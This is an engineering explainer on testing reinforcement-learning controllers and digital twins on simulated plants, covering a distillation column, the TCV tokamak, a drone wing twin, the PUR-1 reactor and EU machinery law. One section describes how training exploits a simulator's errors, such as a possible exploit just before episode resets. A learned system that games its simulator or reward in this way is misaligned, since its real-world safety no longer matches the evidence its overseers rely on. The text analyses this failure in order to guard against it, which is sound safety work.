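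## Learned controllers tested on simulated plants: a distillation column and a tokamak

Virtual commissioning, the testing of control software on a simulated plant, was developed for code that people write and can read. In two recent cases, one at a Japanese chemical plant and one at a Swiss fusion laboratory, the control rules were instead learned by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm uses trial and error, here on a simulated plant. Because the simulator was used to both train and test the controller, a single error in it could affect both the controller and the test results.

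### Virtual commissioning

For the cooling pump, engineers would first model the pump, pipes, valves and tanks, giving each simulated sensor and motor signal the same name as its real counterpart. They would then connect the control code to this model and run a start-up with empty pipes, followed by normal operation with changing demand. Next they would inject faults, such as a jammed valve, a broken sensor wire or a power cut. If the code responded wrongly, they would fix it and run the tests again. Finally, they would repeat some of the tests on the real plant.

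Even a crude plant model can expose many mistakes. Suppose the pump has an interlock, a rule that blocks or stops a machine unless certain conditions hold. It should stop the motor when the inlet pressure is too low, but a programmer has linked it to the outlet sensor. When the simulated inlet pressure falls in the test, the motor keeps running, and the engineers will notice this even if the model's pressures are wrong by 20%. They will also catch start-up steps in the wrong order, alarm limits in the wrong units and, if they use the real control computer, late responses.

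Other results depend heavily on the plant model. Suppose that once a second the controller corrects the flow by 1.5 times the deviation it measures. If the plant responds as modelled, a deviation of *x* becomes *x* − 1.5*x* = −0.5*x* after one second and 0.25*x* after two, and soon disappears. If the real plant responds 40% more strongly, *x* becomes *x* − 2.1*x* = −1.1*x*, and the flow swings wider each second, so code that passed in simulation fails on the real plant. Wear and dirt can change a plant's response in this way, and a model built from design drawings includes neither. The tests also leave out any disturbance that nobody modelled.

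*Digital Twin Validation* (Wild, Hajnorouzi and colleagues, 2024) stresses a further difficulty, the double validation problem. Paired tests can validate a model only if its inputs match those of the plant. For outdoor equipment, these inputs include the weather. A model that assumes too little rain and too much heat loss could reproduce last winter's temperatures but make wrong predictions in the next storm.

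### A distillation column in Japan

A distillation column separates a mixture of liquids by heating it, since the liquid with the lower boiling point evaporates more readily. One column at a plant owned by the chemical company JSR separated two substances with similar boiling points. Its operators had to keep the liquid at a suitable level and the product within specification, while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could disrupt the process by suddenly changing the air temperature. Conventional automatic control could not handle this, so the operators set the valves by hand.

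JSR and Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, gave this job to a reinforcement-learning controller in a project that began in August 2020. The details come from their joint statement (Yokogawa, 2022). Yokogawa had developed the algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018, then tried it on a training rig with three water tanks and on a simulation of an entire vinyl acetate plant.

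For the JSR column, the team built a simulated plant from design information and trained the algorithm on it. They then gave the trained controller past operating data to see whether it was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. Next, they gave it live data and checked whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions. The controller operated the valves only after these checks.

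The check against past data was an open-loop test, so it could show that the controller would have opened a valve where the operators had closed it, but not whether the column would then have recovered. The operators' review added evidence from outside the simulator, because the operators knew how this column behaved in snow. But people who judge instructions one at a time can miss a small bias that builds up over hours.

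The team kept the plant's existing interlocks and ran the controller within the plant's ordinary control system, which works with separate equipment for emergency shutdown and fire protection. They also planned how staff would respond if the AI malfunctioned. A bad command could still have spoiled the product or wasted energy, but it was much less likely to cause an accident unless the protective equipment also failed. The safety argument for the trial therefore rested largely on that equipment, and less on the simulator's accuracy.

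The controller ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The companies said that all the product met the required standards and that staff essentially only had to monitor the process. They gave no figures for how far the liquid level strayed or how well the simulator had predicted the column's behaviour. The trial is therefore good evidence that the controller worked, but it provides little evidence of how accurate the simulator was.

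Even if nothing dangerous happened in those 840 hours, the rule of three only gives an upper bound of about one dangerous event per 280 hours. The whole run also took place in winter.

The controller then ran the column for almost a year, according to Oil Review Middle East's *ENEOS Materials chemical plant adopts Yokogawa’s Autonomous Control AI*. In March 2023, Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials, which had taken over this part of JSR's business, had officially adopted it. The longer run matters because it exposed the controller to other seasons. If it amounted to 8,000 hours without a dangerous event, the upper limit on the rate of such events would fall to about one in 2,700 hours, a tenth of the limit after the first trial. All of that improvement would come from operating the real column.

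### Magnetic control of a fusion plasma

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped chamber for fusion research. Magnetic fields hold a plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas, away from its walls. The TCV tokamak at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, has a chamber 1.5 metres high and 19 magnetic coils for controlling the plasma. Researchers often stretch the plasma vertically because a tall plasma holds its heat better, but it also tends to drift up or down faster and faster. Engineers usually build separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape, and must redo much of this work for each new shape.

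In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) from DeepMind and EPFL replaced those controllers with a single neural network. They trained a separate network for each experiment. Ten thousand times a second, the network reads 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and the targets for that moment, then sets the voltage for every coil.

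The network learned on a simulator called FGE. At each step, FGE finds a plasma shape in which magnetic forces balance the plasma's pressure, and updates the currents in the coils, the surrounding metal and the plasma. It does not calculate how heat and current spread through the plasma, and instead uses adjustable values for the plasma's electrical resistance, its pressure relative to the magnetic pressure, and how strongly the current is concentrated at the centre.

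Nobody can measure these numbers directly during an experiment, so the team drew new values for them at the start of each simulated discharge (one run of the plasma), using ranges based on past experiments. The network did not receive these values, so it had to learn to control the plasma across the whole range. The team also added realistic delays and noise to the simulated sensors, and a delay and a varying offset to the simulated power supplies.

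The team knew that the FGE simulator modelled some conditions poorly. The simulation stopped and gave the network a large penalty whenever it reached one of these conditions or exceeded an operating limit, such as the maximum coil current, so the network learned to avoid both. Degrave and colleagues call this "learned-region avoidance", and they also used it to work around a fault in the real equipment. TCV's power supplies can stick at zero output when a coil's current changes direction and the requested voltage is too low. After the team penalised currents near zero, the network learned to request higher voltages as the current changed direction. The method works only for problems the team already knows about.

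The team then ran the trained networks on TCV without further adjustment. A conventional controller formed the plasma, and then the network took over. In the first test, the network raised the current, stretched the plasma, moved it 10 centimetres and returned it to its starting shape. The typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the current and 0.75 centimetres in the shape, within the targets of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. For four harder shapes, the typical shape error was 0.65 to 1.6 centimetres. The network controlled one of these shapes while a particle beam heated the plasma, which suggests that varying the parameters during training had prepared it for some effects that FGE does not calculate.

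The shape measurements were not fully independent of the simulator. No sensor on TCV measures the plasma's shape directly, so the team reconstructed it after each discharge with a program called LIUQE. LIUQE finds the arrangement of currents that best fits the magnetic readings while keeping the forces in balance, and FGE relies on the same force-balance equation. If the equation leaves something out, both programs could be wrong in the same way. Images of the plasma provide a more independent check, and LIUQE's boundary typically agrees with them to within about 1 centimetre. Some of the reported errors are smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement.

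Training also did not guarantee that the controller would avoid disruptions, which are sudden collapses of the plasma that can damage the machine. For tokamaks that cannot tolerate certain disruptions, Degrave and colleagues recommend a protective layer, such as a simpler backup controller or an interlock. JSR's distillation column had this kind of protection.

### Later tests on the tokamak

In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) tried to make the networks more precise. One change was a stricter reward, which gave the network the full reward only for near-perfect accuracy. They compared errors in simulation with errors on TCV in two tasks. One was to hold the plasma in a constant shape. The other was to position two X-points, places where the plasma's magnetic boundary crosses itself, and bring them close together.

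| Task | Controller | Error in simulation | Error on TCV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a constant shape | Earlier | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Hold a constant shape | Updated training | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Hold a constant shape | Updated training and stricter reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |
| Position two X-points | Earlier | 3.46 cm | 3.66 cm |
| Position two X-points | Stricter reward | 0.27 cm | 1.74 cm |

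In the constant-shape task, the stricter reward halved the error in simulation but raised it by almost a quarter on the real machine. Each TCV figure comes from one discharge, so the rise could be chance. Alternatively, Tracey and colleagues suggest that the more finely tuned network may have performed less well because the plasma's resistance in that discharge was close to the edge of the range used in training. The error started small and grew during the discharge, which fits their explanation.

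In the X-point task, much of the improvement carried over to TCV, where the error fell by about half. But the plasma began to oscillate vertically and disrupted 0.58 seconds after the network took over. The 1.74-centimetre figure covers only the time before control was lost. A certifier who looked only at average accuracy would have preferred this controller to the earlier one, even though its run ended in the kind of failure that matters most for safety.

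Tracey and colleagues concluded that further gains in simulation would soon matter less than closing the gap between simulation and the real machine. They proposed varying the plasma's parameters more realistically and using data from real discharges to adjust the network or the simulator, though such data are scarce. In May 2024 Google DeepMind released another plasma simulator, TORAX, according to an update to its *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022). TORAX calculates how heat and current spread through the plasma, which FGE does not. That could reduce one source of error, but only experiments on a tokamak would show by how much.

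### How training exploits a simulator's errors

When engineers write a controller by hand, most of its behaviour comes from their understanding of the plant, and they use the simulator mainly for tuning and checking. Reinforcement learning keeps whatever behaviour scores well in the simulator, including behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong. For example, if the pump model makes the inlet pressure recover too quickly after a dip, and the reward favours saving energy, training will tend to produce a controller that runs very close to cavitation and relies on the pressure recovering faster than it does in the real pump.

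This happens even when the simulator's errors are random. Imagine 1,000 candidate controllers that would perform equally well on the real pump, with an average flow deviation of 2%. The simulator's estimate for each one is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The most favourable of 1,000 such errors is, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations from the mean, or 0.65 points. The winning controller will therefore appear to have a deviation of about 1.35%, though its real deviation is 2%. A hand-written controller that engineers chose without consulting the simulator would score 2% on average, which is correct. Reinforcement learning tries far more than 1,000 variations and builds on the ones that score well, so it can find much larger errors.

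In the inequality for the cooling pump, training lowers *p_sim*, the failure rate in simulation. It does not directly reduce *d*, the chance of a real failure that the simulator misses, and it may increase *d* by moving the plant into conditions where the simulator is wrong. Engineers tend to validate a simulator with records from the existing controller or from human operators. If the new controller runs the plant differently, those records may contain little data on the conditions it creates.

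It is also hard to say how accurate the simulator must be. For the simple flow controller that corrects by 1.5 times the deviation, an engineer can calculate the accuracy the model needs. The loop stays stable as long as the real plant responds less than a third more strongly than the model. The TCV network, with about 266,000 adjustable parameters, has no comparably simple limit. Wild and colleagues, whose project trains reinforcement-learning controllers on digital twins, say it is unclear how to set a minimum accuracy for the twin because researchers do not fully understand how such controllers learn their behaviour.

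Tracey and colleagues looked for one possible exploit in their training method. Simulating one second of plasma took about five hours on a single processor core, so they divided long discharges into shorter pieces and trained the network on each separately. Because they reset the coil currents at the start of each piece, the network could have learned to raise the currents too far just before a reset, when doing so had no later effect in training. To prevent this, the team also trained it on complete discharges. They found no sign of the problem in simulation or in a test on TCV.

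### Varying the model and testing on a second one

The usual defence, which the TCV team used, is to vary the model during training. Engineers call this domain randomisation, and *AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (Liu and David, 2025) describes it as the most common way to prepare a controller trained in simulation for the real world. If every simulated pump has a different pipe friction, valve response and sensor delay, a trick that works at only one value of friction will score badly overall. Varying the friction can also reveal cavitation that would not appear if the simulation used only the best estimate.

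Randomisation varies the numbers in a model but usually not its equations. If none of the simulated pumps can contain air, a controller that works only without air will do well in all of them. The ranges can also be too narrow, as may have happened with the plasma's resistance. Wider ranges usually make a controller less precise on any one plant, because it must suit many different ones. The failure rate across the randomised models estimates the real failure rate only if the engineers drew the values in proportion to how likely they are. They may not have done so if they chose the ranges to make training robust.

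Developers can also limit the controller's ability to adapt to one simulator. The TCV network has no memory of earlier measurements. Degrave and colleagues thought that adding memory could remove some persistent errors, but warned that it might make the network too specialised to the simulator. As a compromise, Tracey and colleagues calculated the average error in the plasma current outside the network and gave it to the network as an extra input, which considerably reduced the persistent error in simulation.

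A stronger check is to test the finished controller on a simulator that another team has built independently. In the example with 1,000 candidates, if the second simulator's errors are as large as the first's but unrelated to them, the winner's expected score returns to its true value of 2%. If the two simulators' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the expected score is 2 − 0.8 × 0.65, or about 1.5%, and most of the bias remains. Independence therefore matters more than the number of simulators, because two tokamak simulators that both omit the movement of heat could agree and both be wrong.

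Developers also have to keep the second simulator out of training. If they repeatedly adjust the controller until it passes on that simulator, they start to select for its errors as well. The JSR and TCV teams both moved from one simulator to real equipment, and neither describes a test on an independently built simulator.

### Learned safety functions under EU law

In JSR's plant, the interlocks and shutdown equipment did not depend on the learned controller. The law is stricter when the learned software itself provides the protection. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A network that stops a robot arm when a camera shows someone nearby would perform a safety function, while one that adjusts a pump to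 save energy normally would not.

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. Manufacturers will have no transitional period in which they can choose between the two, according to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. A third party must carry out the conformity assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, as the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains. The same applies to such systems built into a machine. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how the machine will behave after it goes on sale, and the software must store data each time a safety function makes a decision, according to CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*.

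The regulation does not define "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, the term covers only software that keeps learning in use, which would exclude a network that stops changing before sale, like those on TCV. Intertek (2025) favours a broader reading, arguing that training has already made such a network complex and hard to predict. On that reading, most machine-learning components that perform safety functions would need outside assessment. Intertek sells certification services and would gain business from the broader reading, but a cautious manufacturer may still prefer to follow it.

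Simulation alone is unlikely to satisfy the regulation. The regulation defines conformity assessment as the process of showing that a product meets the essential health and safety requirements. This definition does not prescribe a method, so simulation results can be part of the evidence. But the requirements apply to the machine itself. In an EU type-examination, one of the available procedures, the assessor examines a specimen of the product as well as its technical documents.

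The EU's AI Act would have applied its requirements for high-risk AI to machinery, alongside the Machinery Regulation. Under an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, the EU will instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those developed for the AI Act to show that they comply. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the regulation's existing safety requirements apply in full in the meantime, and that the effect of the change will depend on the new requirements.

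## Estimating a machine's hidden condition while it runs: a drone's wing and a research reactor

The simulators behind JSR's distillation column and the TCV tokamak were used mostly before the controllers took over. Other twins run alongside a machine and use live readings to estimate conditions that no sensor measures, such as damage inside a wing or the flow of neutrons through a reactor core. If engineers use such an estimate to set how hard the machine runs, a wrong estimate becomes a hazard. A certifier then needs to know how large the error can be and whether the twin's stated uncertainty would reveal it.

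### One cycle of a Kalman filter

State estimation follows the cycle described earlier for the pump's impeller gap. It predicts the machine's condition, compares the prediction with a sensor reading, and corrects it. In a Kalman filter, a widely used estimator, the size of the correction depends on how uncertain the prediction and the reading are.

Take the temperature of the cooling pump's motor. Suppose the filter predicts 70°C with a variance of 4, which means a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The sensor reads 75°C, and its random error has a variance of 1. The filter then calculates:

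gain = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

new estimate = 70 + 0.8 × (75 − 70) = 74°C

new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8

The new variance is smaller than either original variance because the estimate combines both sources of information. During the next second, the temperature can change in ways the model does not predict. If that adds 3.2 to the variance, the next prediction again has a variance of 4, and the gain stays at 0.8.

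Now suppose the sensor has a constant bias and always reads 3 degrees too high. The motor stays at 70°C, and the model simply predicts that the temperature will not change. Without random noise, the filter produces these values:

| Second | Prediction | Reading | Gap | New estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.00 | 73 | 3.00 | 72.40 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 72.40 | 73 | 0.60 | 72.88 | 0.8 |
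| 3 | 72.88 | 73 | 0.12 | 72.98 | 0.8 |
| Later | 73.00 | 73 | 0.00 | 73.00 | 0.8 |

The estimate settles on the wrong value, but the variance does not change, because its formula uses the assumed uncertainties and not the readings. The filter's estimate is 73°C with a 95% range of about 71.2 to 74.8, which excludes the true temperature. The gap between prediction and reading, which might have exposed the fault, has also disappeared. To find the bias, engineers need another source of information, such as a heat calculation based on the motor's current.

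### Damage to a drone's wing

Kapteyn, Pretorius and Willcox built a structural twin of an unmanned aircraft in *A Probabilistic Graphical Model Foundation for Enabling Predictive Digital Twins at Scale* (2020; published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2021). The aircraft has a 12-foot wingspan and custom wings made of plywood ribs and carbon-fibre skin. The twin is designed to estimate damage to the right wing during flight and to choose gentler turns once the wing has weakened.

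The drone's digital twin relies on a library of physics-based models. *From Physics-Based Models to Predictive Digital Twins via Interpretable Machine Learning* (Kapteyn and Willcox, 2020) describes the library in more detail. Each model divides the airframe into small elements and calculates how they deform under load. The models represent damage as a loss of stiffness. The full model has 28 regions that can lose stiffness, but the demonstration uses only two, both on the right wing. The loss in each region can be 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80%, which gives 25 models. The twin can use each model to calculate the strain (relative stretching or compression) at 24 gauges on top of the wing.

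The twin assigns a probability to each damage state and updates these probabilities after every turn. It assumes a region has a 5% chance of losing another 20% of its stiffness in a 2g turn, where lift is twice the aircraft's weight, and a 10% chance in a tighter 3g turn.

An example with invented strains shows how the update works. Suppose a region was known to have lost 40% of its stiffness before a 3g turn, so there is a 1 in 10 chance that it has now lost 60%. The models predict a strain of 1,000 microstrain (millionths) at one gauge if the loss is still 40%, and 1,200 if it is 60%. The gauge reads 1,190, and the twin models its errors as random with a standard deviation of 125. This reading is about 3.2 times as likely with the greater damage, which raises the probability of that damage from 10% to 26%. If three more gauges give equally strong evidence, the probability reaches 92%.

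Before the simulated mission, the team calculated a policy that balanced faster turns against strain on the wing. The aircraft would make 3g turns until the first region had lost 60% of its stiffness, and 2g turns after that. The second region did not affect the choice because damage there hardly changed the wing's strength. During the mission, the twin switched to 2g turns within two time steps of when the true damage required it.

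Only the calibration used a real wing:

| Part of the demonstration | Where the data came from |
|---|---|
| Wing dimensions | Measurements of the real wing, accurate to about 0.5 mm |
| Wing stiffness | Eight laboratory tests with weights of 250 to 1,000 grams near the wing tip |
| Vibration | Five laboratory tests in which the team bent the tip by 10 mm and released it |
| Flight and wing loads | Simulation |
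| Damage during the flight | A sequence chosen by the team |
| Strain readings during the flight | The twin's own structural models, plus random noise |

Kapteyn and Willcox's team had allowed for 5% variation in the carbon fibre's stiffness, and the tests put it 0.73% above the design value with much less uncertainty. But in the simulated mission, the strain readings came from the twin's own models, so the structural model could not be wrong. The team did include two smaller mismatches by making the damage progress differently from the twin's assumptions and the gauges noisier. The mission is therefore good evidence that the updating method works when the structural model is accurate, but it provides no evidence about how closely that model matches a damaged wing. The team lists model discrepancy as a limitation.

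The 92% figure assumes that errors at the four gauges are independent, but an error that affects all of them would be particularly harmful. If the load in a turn is 19% higher than the twin assumes, a region that has lost only 40% of its stiffness will produce readings of 1,190 microstrain at all four gauges, and the twin will wrongly report severe damage. If the load is a sixth lower than assumed, a region that has lost 60% will produce readings of 1,000 microstrain, and the twin will miss the damage. Adding gauges will not help, because they all respond to the same load.

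The twin also has to match every reading to one of its 25 damage states. Damage in one of the other 26 regions could produce readings similar to those from damage in the two regions it covers, or leave the gauges almost unchanged. The aircraft was designed to take interchangeable wings so that the team could fly it with intact and deliberately damaged ones. Flights with known damage would provide the comparison with a real wing that the simulation lacks.

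### Live estimates from a research reactor

Purdue University's PUR-1 is a small reactor for teaching and research, and the first in the United States licensed for fully digital controls. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin that receives the reactor's live signals and updates once a second. Its inputs include the positions of three control rods, the reactor's power and the temperature of the pool around the core.

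The instruments cannot measure the neutron flux (the flow of neutrons) at every point in the reactor core. A detailed simulation can calculate it, but one run took about two hours, or 18 minutes after the team streamlined it. The team therefore ran about 2,500 simulations with different rod positions and trained a neural network to reproduce the resulting three-dimensional flux maps. A second learned model estimates whether the chain reaction is growing or shrinking, and simpler physical equations calculate the power. When the twin loses its connection to the sensors, a Kalman filter continues the estimates from predictions alone.

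The team checked the parts of the twin separately and then together:

| Estimate | Compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Flux from the detailed simulation | More than 60 gold foils placed in the reactor | 6.75% |
| Flux from the neural network | The detailed simulation | 3.62% |
| Flux from the neural network | The gold foils | 17.81% |
| Water temperature near the pool's surface | Earlier measurements | 1.37% |
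| Reactor power from the combined twin | The reactor's instruments | 9.2% |

Neutrons make gold radioactive, so the radioactivity of a foil shows how much flux it received. The network's average error against the foils was almost five times its 3.62% average error against the simulation it was trained on. It was also larger than the combined errors of the network and the simulation, about 10.4%. This may be because the 3.62% is an average over the whole map, while the foils were at the edge of the core. The network was least accurate near the rods, the neutron source and the boundaries of the map, where local errors reached 70%. A certifier who saw only the 3.62% would have a poor idea of the network's accuracy at the foils.

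The 9.2% comes from a test in which operators twice raised the reactor from zero to 10% and then 65% of full power, and returned it to zero. The result met the team's target of more than 90% accuracy, but only for normal start-up, steady running and shutdown, and only for power, which the instruments already measure. The evidence for the hidden quantities is weaker. For example, the team uses its heat simulation to estimate the temperature of the fuel and its metal cladding, but checked that simulation against water temperatures near the surface of the pool.

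The twin receives data from the reactor's control system through a one-way link, so it cannot send commands back. During the test, operators moved the control rods and could use the twin's output as advice. The twin can send commands only to a separate test rig in the pool. The rig moves a container of indium foils, which slightly changes the number of neutrons. In Kritzinger's terms, the system is a digital shadow of the reactor and a digital twin only of the rig.

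The Kalman filter includes an alarm for readings that differ too much from its predictions. With one sensor, the alarm squares the gap between the reading and the prediction, then divides by the gap's expected variance. Ordinary noise pushes the result above 3.84 about 5% of the time, so the alarm can use 3.84 as its threshold. For the motor with the biased sensor, the expected variance is 4 + 1 = 5. The first gap gives 3² / 5 = 1.8, which is too low to trigger the alarm, and the later gaps are even smaller. At one test a second, this threshold also produces about 180 false alarms an hour. Theos and colleagues propose counting alarms over time to distinguish lasting faults from brief changes, but this would not help with the motor because its gap disappears.

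### Wrong parameters or a wrong model

Theos and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error in power to two possible causes: inaccurate curves for the effect of each control rod, and errors that pass from one model to the next. Power readings alone may not show which is to blame. In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a calibration model that makes the problem explicit. In simplified form:

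observation = model(*x*, *θ*) + discrepancy(*x*) + noise

Here *x* stands for conditions that engineers can set or measure, such as pump speed, and *θ* for fixed but unknown parameters, such as pipe friction. The discrepancy is the error that remains when *θ* has its best value. Without restrictions on the discrepancy, any value of *θ* can be paired with a discrepancy that makes the sum fit perfectly (Li and Xiong, 2026, *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*).

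Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) illustrated this with a simple machine that turns effort into work. The model assumes that work = *θ* × effort. The real machine loses a growing share of its output to friction, and *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) gives its formula as

work = 0.65 × effort / (1 + 0.05 × effort)

The true *θ*, the machine's efficiency before friction, is 0.65. If engineers have data for efforts between 0.2 and 4, the straight line that best fits those data has a slope of about 0.57.

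| Effort | Real work | Model with *θ* = 0.57 | Model with *θ* = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 2.17 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| 10 (no data) | 4.33 | 5.70 | 6.50 |

If the engineers leave out the discrepancy, more data will make them more certain that *θ* is 0.57. If they include it, both values of *θ* can fit the data, each with a different discrepancy. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan represented the discrepancy with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves. Their predictions were correct within the range of the data, but they recovered the true *θ* only when they made realistic assumptions about the discrepancy.

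Within the range of the data, the engineers' choice of combination hardly matters, because the parts add up to the same prediction. At an effort of 10, no observation constrains the discrepancy. A Gaussian process centred on zero returns towards zero far from the data, so the prediction drifts back to 5.70 or 6.50, both much too high. The true efficiency gives 6.50, the worse prediction. To extrapolate well, the engineers need both the right *θ* and a sound description of friction.

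*Physical Parameter Calibration* notes that realistic assumptions about the discrepancy work well but require detailed knowledge of its slope, which is hard to obtain. It also examines a simpler constraint, that the discrepancy averages zero over a chosen range. For the simple machine, applying this constraint over all the data again gives a *θ* of 0.57. Applying it only over efforts from 0.2 to 1, where friction matters little, gives 0.63. This approach helps engineers who know where their model is accurate, but they cannot learn this from the data.

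Li and Xiong separate the error caused by a wrong *θ* from the error that would remain even with the true value, and allow both to vary in more complicated ways. They applied the method to mirrors for machines that print computer chips with extreme ultraviolet light. At temperatures far above those in the training data, it predicted the mirrors' behaviour much more accurately than existing methods did. This is encouraging, but when engineers have no better information, the method also assumes that the discrepancy averages zero over chosen ranges.

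Twins of similar machines can also share information. In a simulated example with ten individuals, *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) reduced uncertainty in the physical parameters by 70% on average by having the twins share information about model discrepancy. A fleet of identical drones could benefit in the same way, but if all its data come from gentle flying, sharing them will not show what happens in harder turns.

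The team chose the drone model's damping coefficients to reproduce the measured damping exactly, so the match doesn't test whether the damping equation is right. The stiffness tests used weights of up to 1 kilogram near the wingtip, while a 3g turn loads the whole wing. Applying the test results to the turn relies on the model's assumption that strain rises in proportion to load.

Estimating a live twin's physical parameters and discrepancy together usually takes too much computation for continuous use, according to Chen and colleagues. Many live twins therefore keep the parameters fixed and make the whole correction through a learned discrepancy term.

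### Bounds on learned components

Developers can estimate how wrong a learned component might be in several ways. The simplest is to train an ensemble of perhaps ten networks, each from a different random starting point, and treat differences between their predictions as uncertainty. The predictions often differ more in conditions with little training data. But if none of the training data include air in the pump, all ten networks can predict the same wrong pressure.

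A Gaussian process gives an average prediction and a variance that normally grows with distance from the data. The developer chooses a formula for how similar the outputs should be at nearby inputs, and the width of the bounds depends on that formula. A formula that suits gradual changes would fail where cavitation starts, as would the smoothness assumption discussed earlier.

Conformal prediction sets its bounds from errors on data that the developers kept out of training. Suppose the pump's network makes 99 predictions on such data, and the engineers rank the errors from smallest to largest. If the next case comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it is no larger than the 95th of the original errors is at least 95%. This holds however poor the network is, but a poor network gets wide bounds.

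| Method | What it guarantees | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | No stated coverage without further calibration | Errors that all the networks share |
| Gaussian process | Correct probabilities if its assumptions about smoothness and noise are true | Sudden changes, or wear that alters the relationship it learned |
| Conformal prediction | The stated coverage on average, for any model, if old and new cases are exchangeable | Drift that makes new cases differ from the old ones |

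Cases are exchangeable if their order carries no information. Wear breaks this condition. Suppose the network's pressure errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.05 bar, so bounds of about ±0.1 bar cover 95% of them. If wear shifts every error by 0.05 bar, the same bounds cover only 83%. Successive readings from one pump can also break the condition without any wear, because each depends on the one before.

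Even while the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average over all cases. If the pump runs near cavitation 2% of the time, the bounds could cover 97% of ordinary cases and none of those near cavitation, and overall coverage would still be 95%. The method also doesn't avoid the shortage of data on rare failures. To guarantee finite bounds that fail no more than once in a million cases, it needs about a million held-out cases.

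Many twins need a single bound on the combined error of a physical model and its learned correction. Suppose the error in the physical part of a pressure prediction has a standard deviation of 0.3 bar, and the error in the correction has a standard deviation of 0.4 bar. If the two errors always rise and fall together, the combined standard deviation is 0.7 bar. If they are independent, it is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 bar. If the engineers trained the correction on the physical model's errors, the two errors may largely cancel, and the combined standard deviation could be as low as 0.1 bar. That cancellation may fail in conditions outside the training data.

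In their 2026 review, Chen and colleagues conclude that adding separately estimated bounds does not generally give a reliable total. They describe one controller that adds them anyway, weighting the two parts by a rule of thumb. Other projects carry the uncertainty through the whole calculation. One samples the uncertain parameters of a tumour model to obtain a range of possible responses to radiotherapy, then chooses a treatment with the worst outcomes in mind. Another adds a Gaussian-process correction to a simple model of a racing car. Sampling can preserve the links between different errors, but it may need too many simulations when the twin must make a decision within a second. Chen and colleagues still list treating lack of knowledge and natural variation together as an open problem.

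### Approving a twin that keeps changing

Some updates change a twin's estimates but not the rules that produce them. A Kalman filter produces a new estimate every second with the same equations, which a certifier can test in advance. But retraining the reactor's flux network would change how it turns rod positions into a flux map, so the running model would no longer be the one that was approved.

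Not updating the model is also risky. Theos and colleagues warn that models trained on old or simulated data can become unreliable when the reactor operates outside the conditions those data cover, and they recommend checking the models regularly and retraining them where necessary. *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025) notes that many learned models need retraining for new reactor conditions.

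But collecting new evidence after retraining takes time. The cooling pump's upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 on missed failures required 3,000 paired tests of an hour each, or 125 days of running around the clock. If the twin retrains every week, each version can be tested for at most 168 hours, and the limit rises to about 1 in 56. To carry evidence over from earlier versions, the builder has to show that the update did not introduce new errors.

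One answer is to freeze each version and approve its replacement separately. Chen and colleagues describe a system with two copies of a model. The live copy supports decisions while the system updates the idle copy and tests it on new operating data. The idle copy takes over only if it passes. This is safer than updating the live model unchecked, as some existing systems do. But the new data cover only recent conditions. If the pump has spent the month at moderate speed, a copy that has become worse near cavitation will still pass. The builder can reduce this risk by also testing every version on a fixed set of older, harder cases.

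Bounded updates limit what can change between approvals. The certifier might let the twin adjust its estimate of the gap around the pump's impeller within a range of 0.2 to 0.6 millimetres, once the builder has tested the controller across that range. The approval then covers a set of models instead of one. Limits on a learned correction need more care because small corrections can accumulate. In the earlier example of a control loop that removes a twentieth of the deviation each second, a constant correction of 0.05 bar would eventually add up to 1 bar.

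Drift alarms are meant to detect when the approved model no longer fits the machine. One common method subtracts a small allowance from each prediction error and adds up the results, so that ordinary noise tends to cancel while a lasting shift accumulates. With an allowance of half a standard deviation and an alarm level of five standard deviations, a shift of one standard deviation adds half a standard deviation per reading on average and triggers the alarm after about ten readings. Such alarms can come late because predictions must worsen first. Other alarms compare recent inputs with the distribution of older ones and can give earlier warning, but they may need a lot of data. Neither kind shows by itself whether the model is still good enough for its task, so the builder must revalidate it after an alarm.

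The builder also needs a simple fallback for the time between an alarm and the next approved version. For the drone, the fallback could allow only 2g turns. It would also have to land the drone soon, because under the twin's assumptions each 2g turn still has a 5% chance of worsening the damage in each region. A fallback that waits for an alarm will not respond to an error that raises no alarm, such as the motor sensor's bias. Protective equipment with its own sensors does not depend on the alarm. In PUR-1, the reactor's control system is isolated from the twin's commands. For the pump, a separate temperature switch could stop the motor even when the filter's estimate was in the safe range.

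## A probabilistic twin of London's airspace for testing AI air traffic controllers

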